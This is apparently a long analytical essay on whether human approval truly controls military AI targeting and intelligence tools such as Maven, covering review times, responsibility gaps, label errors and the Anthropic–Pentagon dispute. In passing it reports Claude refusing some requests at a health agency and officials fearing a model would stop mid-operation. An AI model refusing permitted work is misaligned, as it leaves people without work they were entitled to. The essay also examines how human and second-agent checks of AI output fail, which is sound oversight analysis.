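Defenders point out that people often use instruments they don't understand. A pilot can rely on an altimeter without knowing how it works if somebody has tested it and the pilot knows when it tends to fail. By the same reasoning, an officer needs to know how reliable a model is but not how it reached its answer.

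This is a good argument for using a well-tested model, but not for treating the officer's approval as a check on it, just as a pilot's trust in an altimeter isn't a second measurement of the height. Suppose an officer receives 100 proposals from a model and knows only that 90 percent of its proposals are right. The officer can accept them all and be wrong about 10, or reject them all and lose about 90 good ones, but can't pick out the wrong ones without information about the particular targets that didn't come from the model.

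How much of this information is available depends on the type of model, which is why Wood and colleagues want critics to specify the system they mean. In computer vision, the analyst can look at the image and knows what launchers look like, so the analyst doesn't need to know why the model marked a shape as one. Bo and Dorsey also worry that adversaries could cause a model to err by making changes too small for people to notice. If such a change makes the model draw a box around an empty field, an analyst can easily reject it. But when the model overlooks a launcher, the analyst has no box to check, and an explanation of the model's reasoning wouldn't help.

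A model that rates people as likely militants from their phone contacts and movements is much harder to check. A photograph of a man doesn't usually show whether he belongs to an armed group. An officer who sees only a name and a score therefore has nothing to check them against, and the critics' argument holds here.

Showing the officer the data behind the score would help, as one contributor to the AutoPractices Project suggested. If the screen shows that the man's phone spent three nights in a certain building, the officer can look for evidence that someone else was carrying it. The model's internal numbers would provide no such lead. The officer needs facts that somebody can check independently, and a full explanation of the model is neither necessary nor sufficient to provide them.

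### The last person to approve takes the blame

Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when such a system fails, despite having little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system and its builders, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by taking the force of a crash. Bode applies the idea to the military, where the human in the loop may still count as the main moral decision-maker in a process they barely influence.

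After the strike on the crane, investigators would easily find the analyst who confirmed the launcher. They might have more trouble finding the engineer who set the confidence threshold or the manager who decided how many alerts one analyst should handle, though either might have influenced the result more than the analyst did.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and concluded that, on the available evidence, people cannot do what the policies ask of them. He argues that the policies also create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability for faulty tools. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that their form of human oversight works, and that the public then review the plan.

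The defenders answer that command responsibility does not lapse, so somebody above the analyst is always responsible. This is correct as a statement of military duty, but criminal law is narrower. It holds commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A model can't commit a crime, and an analyst's honest mistake usually isn't one. A commander can therefore remain fully responsible for a wrong strike without any court holding anyone to account for it.

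That would be a "responsibility gap", which Bode also discusses. It differs from the crumple zone because nobody takes the blame for the mistake, rather than the analyst. The 2019 strike in Syria looks more like a gap. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results, so it is unclear whether anyone took the blame. One case can't show which problem is more common.

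The reply about command responsibility also works better for some people than for others. Blame improves future decisions only if the person could have acted differently. It makes sense to hold a commander responsible if they can reject a model, ask for more analysts or lower the quota. An analyst who can do none of these things can reasonably be held responsible only for careless mistakes they had time to avoid. The reply therefore answers the critics' complaint about the last person to approve only if investigators look further up the chain of command.

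Commanders may also lack guidance on how to meet their responsibility. An article about command responsibility on The Cove, the Australian Army site, ends with five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet provide them.

### What the critics' safeguards would cost

Most of these critics want militaries to use the software differently and do not call for a complete ban. The AutoPractices Project recommends limits on the overall speed of decision-making, cross-checks of the system's output, ways to override it, independent audits, and logs of the targeting process. It also suggests collecting data during use, as an airliner's black box does. Dorsey wants planned pauses for legal judgement, with more time for riskier decisions. ICRC (2022) calls for limits on the duration, area and scale of autonomous weapons use. Capping the number of targets that a decision-support system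 proposes would apply the same idea.

A minimum review time would address the argument from speed most directly. The table shows how it would limit the number of decisions made by a cell of 20 people who do nothing but check proposals, compared with the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

| Minimum time per proposal | Proposals that 20 people can check in an hour | People needed to check 1,000 an hour |
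|---|---|---|
| 72 seconds | 1,000 | 20 |
| 5 minutes | 240 | 84 |
| 20 minutes | 60 | 334 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 1,000 |

With a 20-minute minimum, the cell would make 6 percent as many decisions as the Army wants. No crew could wait that long with a missile approaching, so the rule would need an emergency exception, which units would be tempted to overuse. The rule also wouldn't ensure that anyone thinks, since a tired analyst can just wait until the 20 minutes have passed.

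A cap on volume would remove some of the temptation to hurry, but the cell would check fewer real targets. Suppose the software flags 300 launchers, of which 200 are real, and the cell may accept only the top 60. With a good ranking, perhaps 50 of those would be real, leaving 150 real launchers unchecked. If the task is to warn of an attack, one of those 150 could matter more than everything the cell checked. If the targets are bridges, the delay matters much less because they will still be there next week. A single cap for all kinds of work would therefore be a mistake.

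Records of rejected suggestions would be much easier to keep, because software can log every click along with what was on the screen. Written reasons take longer. If each took a minute, an analyst who rejected 60 suggestions in a shift would spend an hour writing them. Requiring reasons only for rejections would also make accepting the easier choice, which is the opposite of what the critics want. The agency could instead ask for reasons for a random sample of both acceptances and rejections.

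Showing more options would counter the narrow list, but people need time to read them, and the AutoPractices Project recognises that too much information can overload the user. A reasonable compromise might be a short list that shows how many options were discarded and lets the user open them.

Green's proposal would add time before release rather than during operations. The NGA took about nine months to accredit its first two models, and accreditation would take longer if the agency also had to test whether analysts catch the models' mistakes. Such a test might show that an agency needs more analysts or should stop requiring approval where it does no good.

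The safeguards can be stricter for some tasks than for others. Bode suggests that a shift towards the machine may be less of a problem in data processing than in nominating targets. An agency that agreed could have its analysts spend less time checking counts of parked aircraft and more time checking proposed targets, especially people whom a model has identified from their phone records.

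## The view that some decisions should be delegated to machines

An agency that stopped checking a model's counts of parked aircraft would have delegated the counting to the model. Some people would accept or even welcome this, provided the agency admitted it. They think machines already make many small decisions in intelligence work, and that the phrase "people decide" hides them. An official who maintains that people make every decision has no reason to set a standard for those a machine makes.

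Few officials say outright that some decisions should be delegated to machines. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, comes close. In a podcast in March 2026 he said that the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek. The NGA's director implied something similar when she promised to keep people in the loop "on decisions that matter the most". *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Annett and Giordano, published by the National Defense University, goes further than most of the officials running the Pentagon's AI programme would, describing the programme as "a reconfiguration of decision-making authority".

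### The reasons for delegating

One argument for delegation is the volume of data. If the NGA's data triples in ten years, it grows by about 12 percent a year, and if it triples in five, by about 25 percent. To keep people looking at the same share of the data, the agency would have to expand its staff at the same rate. With a fixed staff, that share falls by two-thirds by the time the data has tripled, so the agency delegates more each year even if nobody decides to. This is a good argument for letting models sort images. It is weaker for delegating decisions about targets, because the number of enemy launchers doesn't triple when satellites photograph them three times as often.

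Michael's main argument for delegation is speed. He gave the example of Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield based partly in space, having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. According to SecurityWeek, he said a human operator might not be able to tell what they were aiming at. He considered an autonomous response low-risk because it would take place in space, against an object that was already attacking. In an interview with Pirate Wires, he said AI might also distinguish a warhead from a decoy and choose the weapon.

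It is hard to object to delegating the decision when a missile really is attacking, since waiting for a person would mean being hit. But the risk is low only if the system has identified the missile correctly. A system that mistook a satellite launch for an attack could start a war. The example also has little to do with most intelligence analysis, where the reader can usually wait an hour. When a warning can't wait, software could send it at once and an analyst could confirm or withdraw it ten minutes later.

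The remaining arguments concern the value of the human check. People sometimes reject a machine's correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and these rejections matter more as the machine becomes more accurate. Suppose a model names the aircraft in 1,000 images and gets 20 wrong. An analyst spends a full day checking them all and catches 10 of the 20 errors, but also overturns 3 percent of the 980 correct answers, which adds 29 new errors. The total rises from 20 errors to 39.

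In general, a check reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

where e is the model's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the person catches, and f is the share of its correct answers that the person overturns. With a 2 percent error rate and half the errors caught, f has to stay below about 1 percent. If the model were wrong 10 percent of the time, the analyst could overturn more than 5 percent of its correct answers and still do some good.

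The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the model's 20 errors count as 200 units of harm, and the analyst's check reduces this to 129 (10 × 10 + 29). The same check can therefore add harm when the task is counting aircraft but reduce it when the task is identifying targets.

An agency can use this reasoning only if it has measured all three quantities under working conditions. A model that beats analysts on last year's test images may do worse than the analysts against a new kind of decoy. Advocates of delegation therefore need the same evidence as defenders of the human check, and the NGA has published very little of it.

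### Iran Air Flight 655

Advocates can point to the case of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. In the usual account, the ship's Aegis combat system had the right information and the crew overrode it.

The US military's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports much of this. The ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a civilian air route and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending and had sent a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He thought stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort what they saw. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats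 at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes to decide about the aircraft.

But Aegis had not advised the captain to hold fire, so he did not override its advice. The system tracked the aircraft, and the crew had to work out what kind it was. The fighter code may also have been a real signal. One operator had probably left his equipment set to the area around the airliner's departure airport, where it could have picked up a military aircraft. The altitude didn't appear on the large screens in front of the captain, and the investigation led to recommendations for better displays.

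The case is thus good evidence that people under stress can misread correct data. It is weaker evidence on whether a machine should have made the decision. The airliner was approaching and did not answer warnings, so a system with a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that did both would also have shot it down. If the rule had also required a descent or a military code, the system would not have fired, as long as it didn't make the operator's mistake about the code. Under either rule, whoever wrote it would have made the decision months earlier.

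Other cases count against delegating decisions to machines. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite system's warning of American missiles was false.

### AI agents and what people still approve

Most of the recent plans concern AI agents, which are models that carry out several steps on their own and choose each step based on the last. An agent asked whether anything has changed at an air base might select images, run a detection model on them, search old reports, and write a draft. If the task takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 98 percent of the time, all ten will be right in about 82 percent of cases. A person who approves only the draft does not see the steps that led to it.

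A second agent can supervise the first. If it caught half of the faulty drafts, the rest would get through on 9 percent of requests, down from 18 percent. It would probably catch fewer if both agents used the same model, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, in part to develop "agentic" workflows. The announcements described the purpose in general terms and did not specify what a person would approve.

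The strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 goes much further (Department of War, 2026). It aims to make the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, an "AI-first" force. One of its seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Another project, Enterprise Agents, covers office work. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that a model doesn't behave quite as people intended.

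The strategy does not require a person to approve any step in the kill chain, but it does not forbid such a requirement either, so existing rules would still apply. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The memo contains no provision removing it and doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, where the requirement appears. The memo sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The directive is not a statute, so the board could conceivably waive parts of it, but this is a guess about how the board would interpret its powers.

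The strategy's timetable may affect human checks more than its omissions do. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, while the NGA needed about nine months to accredit its first two. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". A unit that checked every output carefully would score poorly on speed, and would need a good measure of avoided mistakes to offset that.

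The NGA's AI blueprint is meant to follow this strategy. In May 2026 the director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, called it a plan for "becoming an AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense. The blueprint was still forthcoming in June. It covers the whole cycle of intelligence work, as well as acquisition, business operations and AI governance. Officials have not publicly specified what people will approve, apart from the director's phrase about the decisions that matter most.

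MeriTalk reported that Rear Admiral Baker, speaking at a technology conference in June, described a less obvious use of AI that he found especially challenging. The agency receives more requests than it can meet, and it wants AI to help match them to its resources and describe the risk of leaving the rest unmet. Executives would still make these "risk-based decisions". Yet if a model describes a neglected region as low-risk, the agency may collect few images of it, and then no analyst will be able to find out that the model was wrong.

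The CIA's planned AI "co-workers" will draft key judgements, and an analyst will presumably still have to adopt or rewrite them. The agency has already produced a machine-written report, which suggests that this won't always happen. With Claude, some of the human approval comes before anyone uses it. Court records show that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version and then approve it for operational use. They approve the model in general, before it is used on any particular report.

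### Matching delegation to the task

Some people take a position between requiring human approval for every decision and delegating freely, and hold that delegation should depend on the task. Much of the difference between tasks is in how much harm an error does and whether anyone can undo it. The NGA's work includes four tasks that differ a lot in both respects.

| Task | If the model raises a false alarm | If the model misses something | Can people undo the error? | What an agency could delegate |
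|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting images | An analyst wastes a minute | A launcher goes unseen | Usually, since the image stays in the archive, but the lost warning time is gone | The ranking, with random checks of low-ranked images |
| Issuing a navigation warning | Ships take a needless detour | A ship may hit a hazard | A second message cancels a false warning, but nothing undoes a wreck | Issuing warnings, while a person approves cancelling them |
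| Publishing a detection | Readers believe in a launcher that isn't there | Readers may think the area is clear | Partly, since a correction may not reach everyone who used the report | Routine counts that carry a machine-generated label |
| Proposing a target | People may attack the wrong object | An enemy weapon may survive | Only until the strike | The search and the gathering of evidence, while a person makes the identification |

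The navigation warning shows that asking whether a machine should do a task is often too broad. A false warning wastes fuel, but a missing one can lead to deaths, so a machine could issue warnings on its own and need a person's permission to withdraw them. The agency would get most of the speed, and a person would still make the decision where a mistake is worst.

Publishing detections is the hardest task to decide whether to delegate, because the harm from a mistake depends on how the reader uses the detection. The NGA's detections feed more than 40 military tools, so a detection released for a morning count could become a proposed target by the afternoon. A sensible rule would tie the check to the use, so that anyone adding an unchecked detection to a targeting list would first have to get a person to examine the image.

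Critics of current practice would say that a proposed target is reversible only if somebody later examines it properly. They are right, and this limits the middle position. If an agency treats proposals as low-risk because a commander will review them, and the commander trusts them because the agency produced them, nobody properly checks them.

Reversibility also does not help when every option is irreversible. In Michael's missile example, nobody can undo the interception or the impact. The decision then depends on how accurate the system is and how much time there is, and people have to settle both questions before the missile appears.

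### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed whether a supplier may limit what the military delegates to machines. The lawsuit that followed made much of their correspondence public, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes both sides at length.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for terms that would permit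 "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive (Amodei, 2026) called partially autonomous weapons vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he said that today's frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that proper guardrails didn't yet exist. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve reliability. He objected to mass surveillance, however, because he thought it incompatible with democratic values and feared that AI could assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a full picture of anyone's life.

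The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February but said that no supplier would hold "any veto power" over his department. Two days later his spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in the disputed uses. AP's *US military would only use Anthropic’s AI technology in legal ways* reports that he called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the Pentagon did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

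The two sides did disagree, although it can look as if neither wanted what they were fighting over. Parnell's phrase is looser than Anthropic's limit, which covered weapons that automate both selecting and engaging targets. His statement would allow an officer to send out a drone that selects its own targets, which Anthropic's terms apparently would prohibit. However, Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was amenable to automation in missile defence.

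Michael's memo of 2 March gave the reasons for treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk and also accused the company of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If they did say this, an officer would understandably object. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations apart from its usage policy.

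The memo also complained that Anthropic had questioned a use of its model that the contract permitted. Michael was probably describing this episode on the podcast. According to Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used its AI in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. No one disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that he did not object to that use.

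Anthropic and the Pentagon both called Claude unreliable, but Anthropic feared that it would act and make a lethal mistake, while the Pentagon feared that it would refuse or stop working in the middle of an operation. Neither side claimed in its published case that Claude was accurate enough to select targets on its own.

President Trump issued his order against Claude on 27 February. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

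The courts have since split over the two designations. On 27 August the California court ruled that the first was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers a risk from "any person". The majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it was enough that Claude had refused some requests at another agency, that Anthropic had questioned a potential operation, and that a refusal in combat might lead to deaths. The refusals were at the Centers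 for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and the California court had found that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but an injunction blocks the wider ban.

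On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on a minor site. The prohibition he described is much wider than the two limits in the court record. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. He did not say whether that includes intelligence analysis, which Anthropic had always been willing to support.

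## Does training a model give people control over its output?

Anthropic trained Claude, but hardly anyone would say that the company therefore decided what Claude told an officer about a particular air base. Officials come close to this reasoning when they suggest that people make the decisions because analysts label the data and refine the model. Whitworth never put the argument in one sentence, but he told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that labelling shares analysts' experience with the model, and later that Maven is not a decision-maker. When his interviewer asked whether the AI therefore gave more weight to human judgement, he replied that speed and scale were the watchwords, which left the question open.

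### What labels and corrections can change

The people who choose a detection model's classes determine what it can detect. Labeling also lets people pass on experience that would be hard to write down. Whitworth recalled a question about whether the NGA should encourage staff who weren't comfortable with AI to retire early. He said the meeting on it was about the fastest he had ever had, because people with 20 to 40 years in the job were the ones who could teach the models nuance.

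People can also correct a model's errors by retraining it. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) tested an excavator detector and found that 19 percent of its alerts were wrong. Many of the false alerts were ground graders, which look similar. The researchers gave graders their own class and retrained the model, and the share of wrong alerts fell to 9 percent. The correction had the intended effect, which is evidence that training gives people control over a model's output. However, the researchers illustrated the improvement on the same construction site where they had shown the errors, and a new site might have had other look-alikes.

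### Writing a rule and deciding a case

People who label 3,000 launchers in training images influence what the model does with the next image, but they don't decide whether that image shows a launcher. Similarly, if a parliament bans knives on trains and a painter boards with a palette knife, a judge has to decide whether the ban covers it. The members of parliament influenced that decision but didn't make it, and most of them never thought about palette knives.

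A defender could answer that a judge has discretion and a model doesn't. Once trained, a detection model normally gives the same image the same score, which makes it more like a speed camera. If the camera triggers a fine for everyone driving above 70, then whoever set that limit did in a sense decide to fine a driver doing 85, even without knowing about that driver.

In one respect, labellers have less control over a model than a parliament has over a speed limit, because a parliament chooses the words of its rule and can read them. Labellers supply only examples. Training finds a rule that fits those examples, but it is spread over millions of numbers that nobody can read as a rule. The labellers are like a court whose clerk has studied 3,000 of its judgments and now decides new cases alone.

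The speed camera differs from the palette knife because the people who made the rule could predict the result. This suggests that training gives people control over a model's output to the extent that they could have foreseen it, and only influence beyond that. If a model has learned from thousands of pictures of launchers in open desert, all from one type of satellite, people can probably foresee its output for the next such picture, but its output for other pictures is harder to foresee.

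### Snow, jungle and ocean spray

Much of Maven's early training data was drone video from the Middle East. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Katrina Manson said the models were less accurate when the military used them elsewhere. In the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The models there failed to recognise tanks, couldn't detect when a tank had lost its turret, and couldn't pick out objects in snow.

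Maven overlooked tanks in snow in Ukraine, though nobody had decided that it should. The people who labelled the desert footage presumably wanted it to find military vehicles anywhere, so it would be odd to say they controlled output that went against their intentions.

*A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) tested a civilian search-and-rescue model on images with and without simulated snowflakes. The model was 73 percent accurate without the snowflakes and 58 percent accurate with them. It wasn't very accurate even without snow, so we can't infer much about Maven from the size of the drop, but the test shows that weather can affect a model's accuracy even when the target is the same.

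Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* lists snow, dense foliage and decoys among the things known to hinder Maven. An agency can prepare for snow by collecting images in winter, but decoys are harder to prepare for because an adversary can always build a new one that no labeller has seen.

Changes in the sensor also cause problems. According to Manson, the US began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and the military has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that recognises a Chinese destroyer. But some of these models run on video from vessels with a single camera, and a drop of ocean spray can interfere with tracking. She said accuracy was still lower than anyone would want.

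*Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), by SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants faster adoption of AI, takes the opposite view. It calls computer vision mature and says the problem is getting agencies to use it. It considers two functions proven: detecting changes from a known baseline and tracking objects over time. SCSP may well be right about places like an airfield that analysts have watched for years, where engineers can collect plenty of local images. But Manson's examples are about the first weeks somewhere new, and a new war is one of the main reasons for wanting the models.

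People eventually improved the models in Ukraine. The US collected more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain the models. Scores began to recover, but Manson said this took time. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, writes that by May 2022, about three months into the war, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine after resolving some early technical difficulties. Frequent use doesn't prove that the models had become accurate, however. Until the new versions arrived, the people correcting the models had control only over a future version.

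Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, express this race between correction and change as an equation:

rate of change in the model's competence = a × F − b × σ

Here F is the feedback from people, σ is how unstable the environment is, and a and b are weights. Competence rises only while the feedback term is larger than the instability term. A deployed model that learns nothing between releases effectively has an F of zero, so its competence can only stay level or fall until the next release. In the simulation by Maathuis and Cools, feedback improves the model within the first 30 minutes of a planning session. The simulation's starting values are hypothetical, though, and in 2022 Maven's suppliers needed new images before they could correct anything.

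### How Maven compared with people

In the best-known comparison between Maven and people, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, while analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 percent, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. US officials also told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy could drop below 30 percent. Newswav places that drop in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. This is surprising because the training data emphasised deserts, and the retelling may have lost a detail. If it is correct, the model could become much less accurate even on the kind of terrain its training emphasised, once the weather had changed the landscape.

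These figures are hard to interpret. Suppose they measure recall, the share of launchers found, and that 100 launchers are spread evenly over a day's images. An analyst with time for only a tenth of the images would find about 8 launchers. The model could search all the images and mark 60, along with false alarms that somebody would have to reject, so it would be more useful despite being less accurate. If both searched every image and their misses were unrelated, they would find 94 between them. Kraus reports that during a live raid, an early Maven model detected someone in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

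Maven's developers made a similar argument. Manson said they struggled to test accuracy partly because they had no human baseline, and they thought it unfair to compare a model with people because it could search areas that no person could cover. Human baselines are also less stable than they look. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes three measurements of how often people misread the handwritten digits in one dataset: 2.5, 1.51 and 2.37 percent. The highest is about two-thirds above the lowest, and reading a digit is much easier than identifying a vehicle under netting.

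A single accuracy figure can be almost meaningless when the object is rare. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) makes this point about software that searches for terrorist propaganda, and it applies equally to launchers. If 100 of 100,000 tiles contain a launcher, a model that never marks anything is correct on 99.9 percent of them.

Bloomberg's figures describe models from before the Sequoia labelling contract, and no newer figures comparing models with people seem to be public. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a 2024 report, traces the NGA's claim that its models match or exceed human performance to a speech Whitworth gave in May of that year, soon after the Bloomberg figures appeared. The figures and the claim could both be true if they refer to different models, objects or people. Without the test conditions, an outsider can't tell whether the models had improved or the agency had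 run an easier test.

### Errors in the labels

Any accuracy test depends on correct labels for what the images show, and Maven's early labels were poor. Manson said the team first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried a series of companies, with varying success, and she said problems remain.

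A model can tolerate a lot of random error. Suppose labellers overlook 10 percent of launchers at random and wrongly mark 1 percent of empty tiles. Among tiles that each have a chance p of containing a launcher, the share with the label "launcher" would be

0.9p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.89p

This still rises with p, so a model trained on enough of these labels could rank the tiles correctly. Its scores for likely launchers would be somewhat too low, but engineers could compensate by lowering the confidence threshold.

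Consistent errors are more harmful. Suppose the labellers again overlook 10 percent of launchers, but this time always the half-hidden ones, because the labelling rules don't mention them. The model then learns to treat half-hidden launchers as background. If the same people label the test images, the test won't reveal the problem.

Suppose the test images contain 200 launchers, 20 of them half hidden and unlabelled. A model that finds 170 of the labelled launchers and none of the others has a reported recall of 94 percent and a true recall of 85 percent. A better model that also finds 15 of the half-hidden launchers gets the same reported recall, but those 15 are counted as false alarms, so an agency that relied on the scores would release the worse model.

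In this example the labels did determine the output, as the inference requires. But the model learned a habit from them that nobody had chosen and that an experienced analyst would have corrected, so the labellers had a lot of influence over the model without anyone controlling it.

Disagreements can also get lost. If three labellers split two to one over what a shape under netting is, and the agency keeps only the majority's answer, the model learns a disputed label as fact. An analyst who later sees a high score for a similar shape has no way of knowing that the labellers disagreed about the earlier one.

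### Labels that a model suggests

Labelling is faster when a model draws the boxes first and people correct them. Similarly, CSIS reports that Maven's users can validate the labels made by Maven's models. The NGA hopes to get training labels from its analysts' ordinary work. If detections that people accept become training labels, the model learns partly from its own output.

The danger lies mostly in what the model leaves out, because a labeller can see a wrong box but has to search for a missing one. Suppose a model finds 80 percent of launchers and suggests the labels for a new batch of images. Labellers then add a share r of the launchers that it missed. The next version trains only on this batch, and it finds 90 percent of the kinds of launcher that have labels and none of the kinds that don't. If the old model missed a share m of all launchers, the new one will find

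0.9 × (1 − (1 − r) × m)

| Share of all launchers found | Labellers add a quarter of the missed launchers | Labellers add three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 80% | 80% |
| Second version | 77% | 86% |
| Third version | 74% | 87% |
| After many versions | 69% | 87% |

In the middle column, people approve every label in every batch, and the model still gets worse. A test with labels made in the same way would not reveal the decline, because it would show a recall of about 90 percent for each new version. The example is deliberately pessimistic, since an agency would normally keep its older hand-made labels in the training set, which would slow the decline or prevent it. The agency could also have some people label images without seeing the model's suggestions, and use those images for testing.

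The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. The NGA doesn't seem to have said how many of its labels begin as a model's suggestion, or how often labellers change them. Volunteers who were bored enough to write swear words on the images would probably have accepted most suggestions, but professional labellers with a second person checking their work may do much better.

### Language models and other people's choices

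Training gives analysts the least influence over large language models, which have already learned from web text, books, code and other broad sources, as CSIS notes. Suppose the NGA fine-tuned a language model on 10,000 of its own reports, each 1,000 words long, for a total of ten million words. If the developer had already trained the model on ten trillion words, only about one word in every million would come from the agency.

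The share understates the agency's influence, because fine-tuning comes last and can thoroughly change how a model writes. It is less likely to change everything the model has learned elsewhere, such as which armies hide launchers in tunnels. Even analysts who had read all 10,000 reports couldn't predict when a draft would draw on them rather than on an old web page. The company also decides what the model refuses to do, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found with Claude.

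However, analysts can instruct a language model about the case in front of them. Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe Maven Agent Studio, which gives users interactive assistants with their organisation's information and tools. An analyst could tell such an assistant to use only this week's reports, or ask it for evidence against its conclusion. An analyst can't instruct a plain detection model to look again under camouflage netting. Instructions to a language model give the analyst control over a single output, regardless of who trained the model.

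Vision models can also depend on a supplier. After Google left Maven, the team kept using Google's algorithms, which a startup called Xnor.ai maintained. Apple bought Xnor.ai in early 2020 and ended the work. Analysts who found a mistake in those models could then no longer get Xnor.ai to fix it, however good the labels were.

### Control in the organisation and in the person

Even when training gives people control over a model's output, other people usually approve that output. A contractor's employee draws the boxes, an engineer or manager sets the threshold, an analyst confirms the detection and a commander orders the strike. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* describes how several people and connected systems can take part in one decision to use force. It also cites an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work, so most of the human judgement may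 come before the commander is involved.

An organisation can control something that its individual members can't. A railway controls its timetable, although no train driver can change it. The NGA may control its models in the same way, but the claim that people decide usually refers to the person who approves a detection or a strike.

Suppose a model had no snowy images in its training data, and a commander is relying on one of its detections for a strike in the snow. The model's engineer knows about the gap in the training data but not about the strike, and the commander doesn't know about the gap. They would know enough to distrust the detection only if they shared what they know.

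Some users have helped to shape the software they use. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps and technology companies developed the Maven Smart System together in a series of exercises. A soldier who reported a fault could later judge whether the developers had fixed it. Helping to shape a system probably gives users no more control over it in use than this. But every combatant command now uses the system, and most of its users probably had no part in those exercises.

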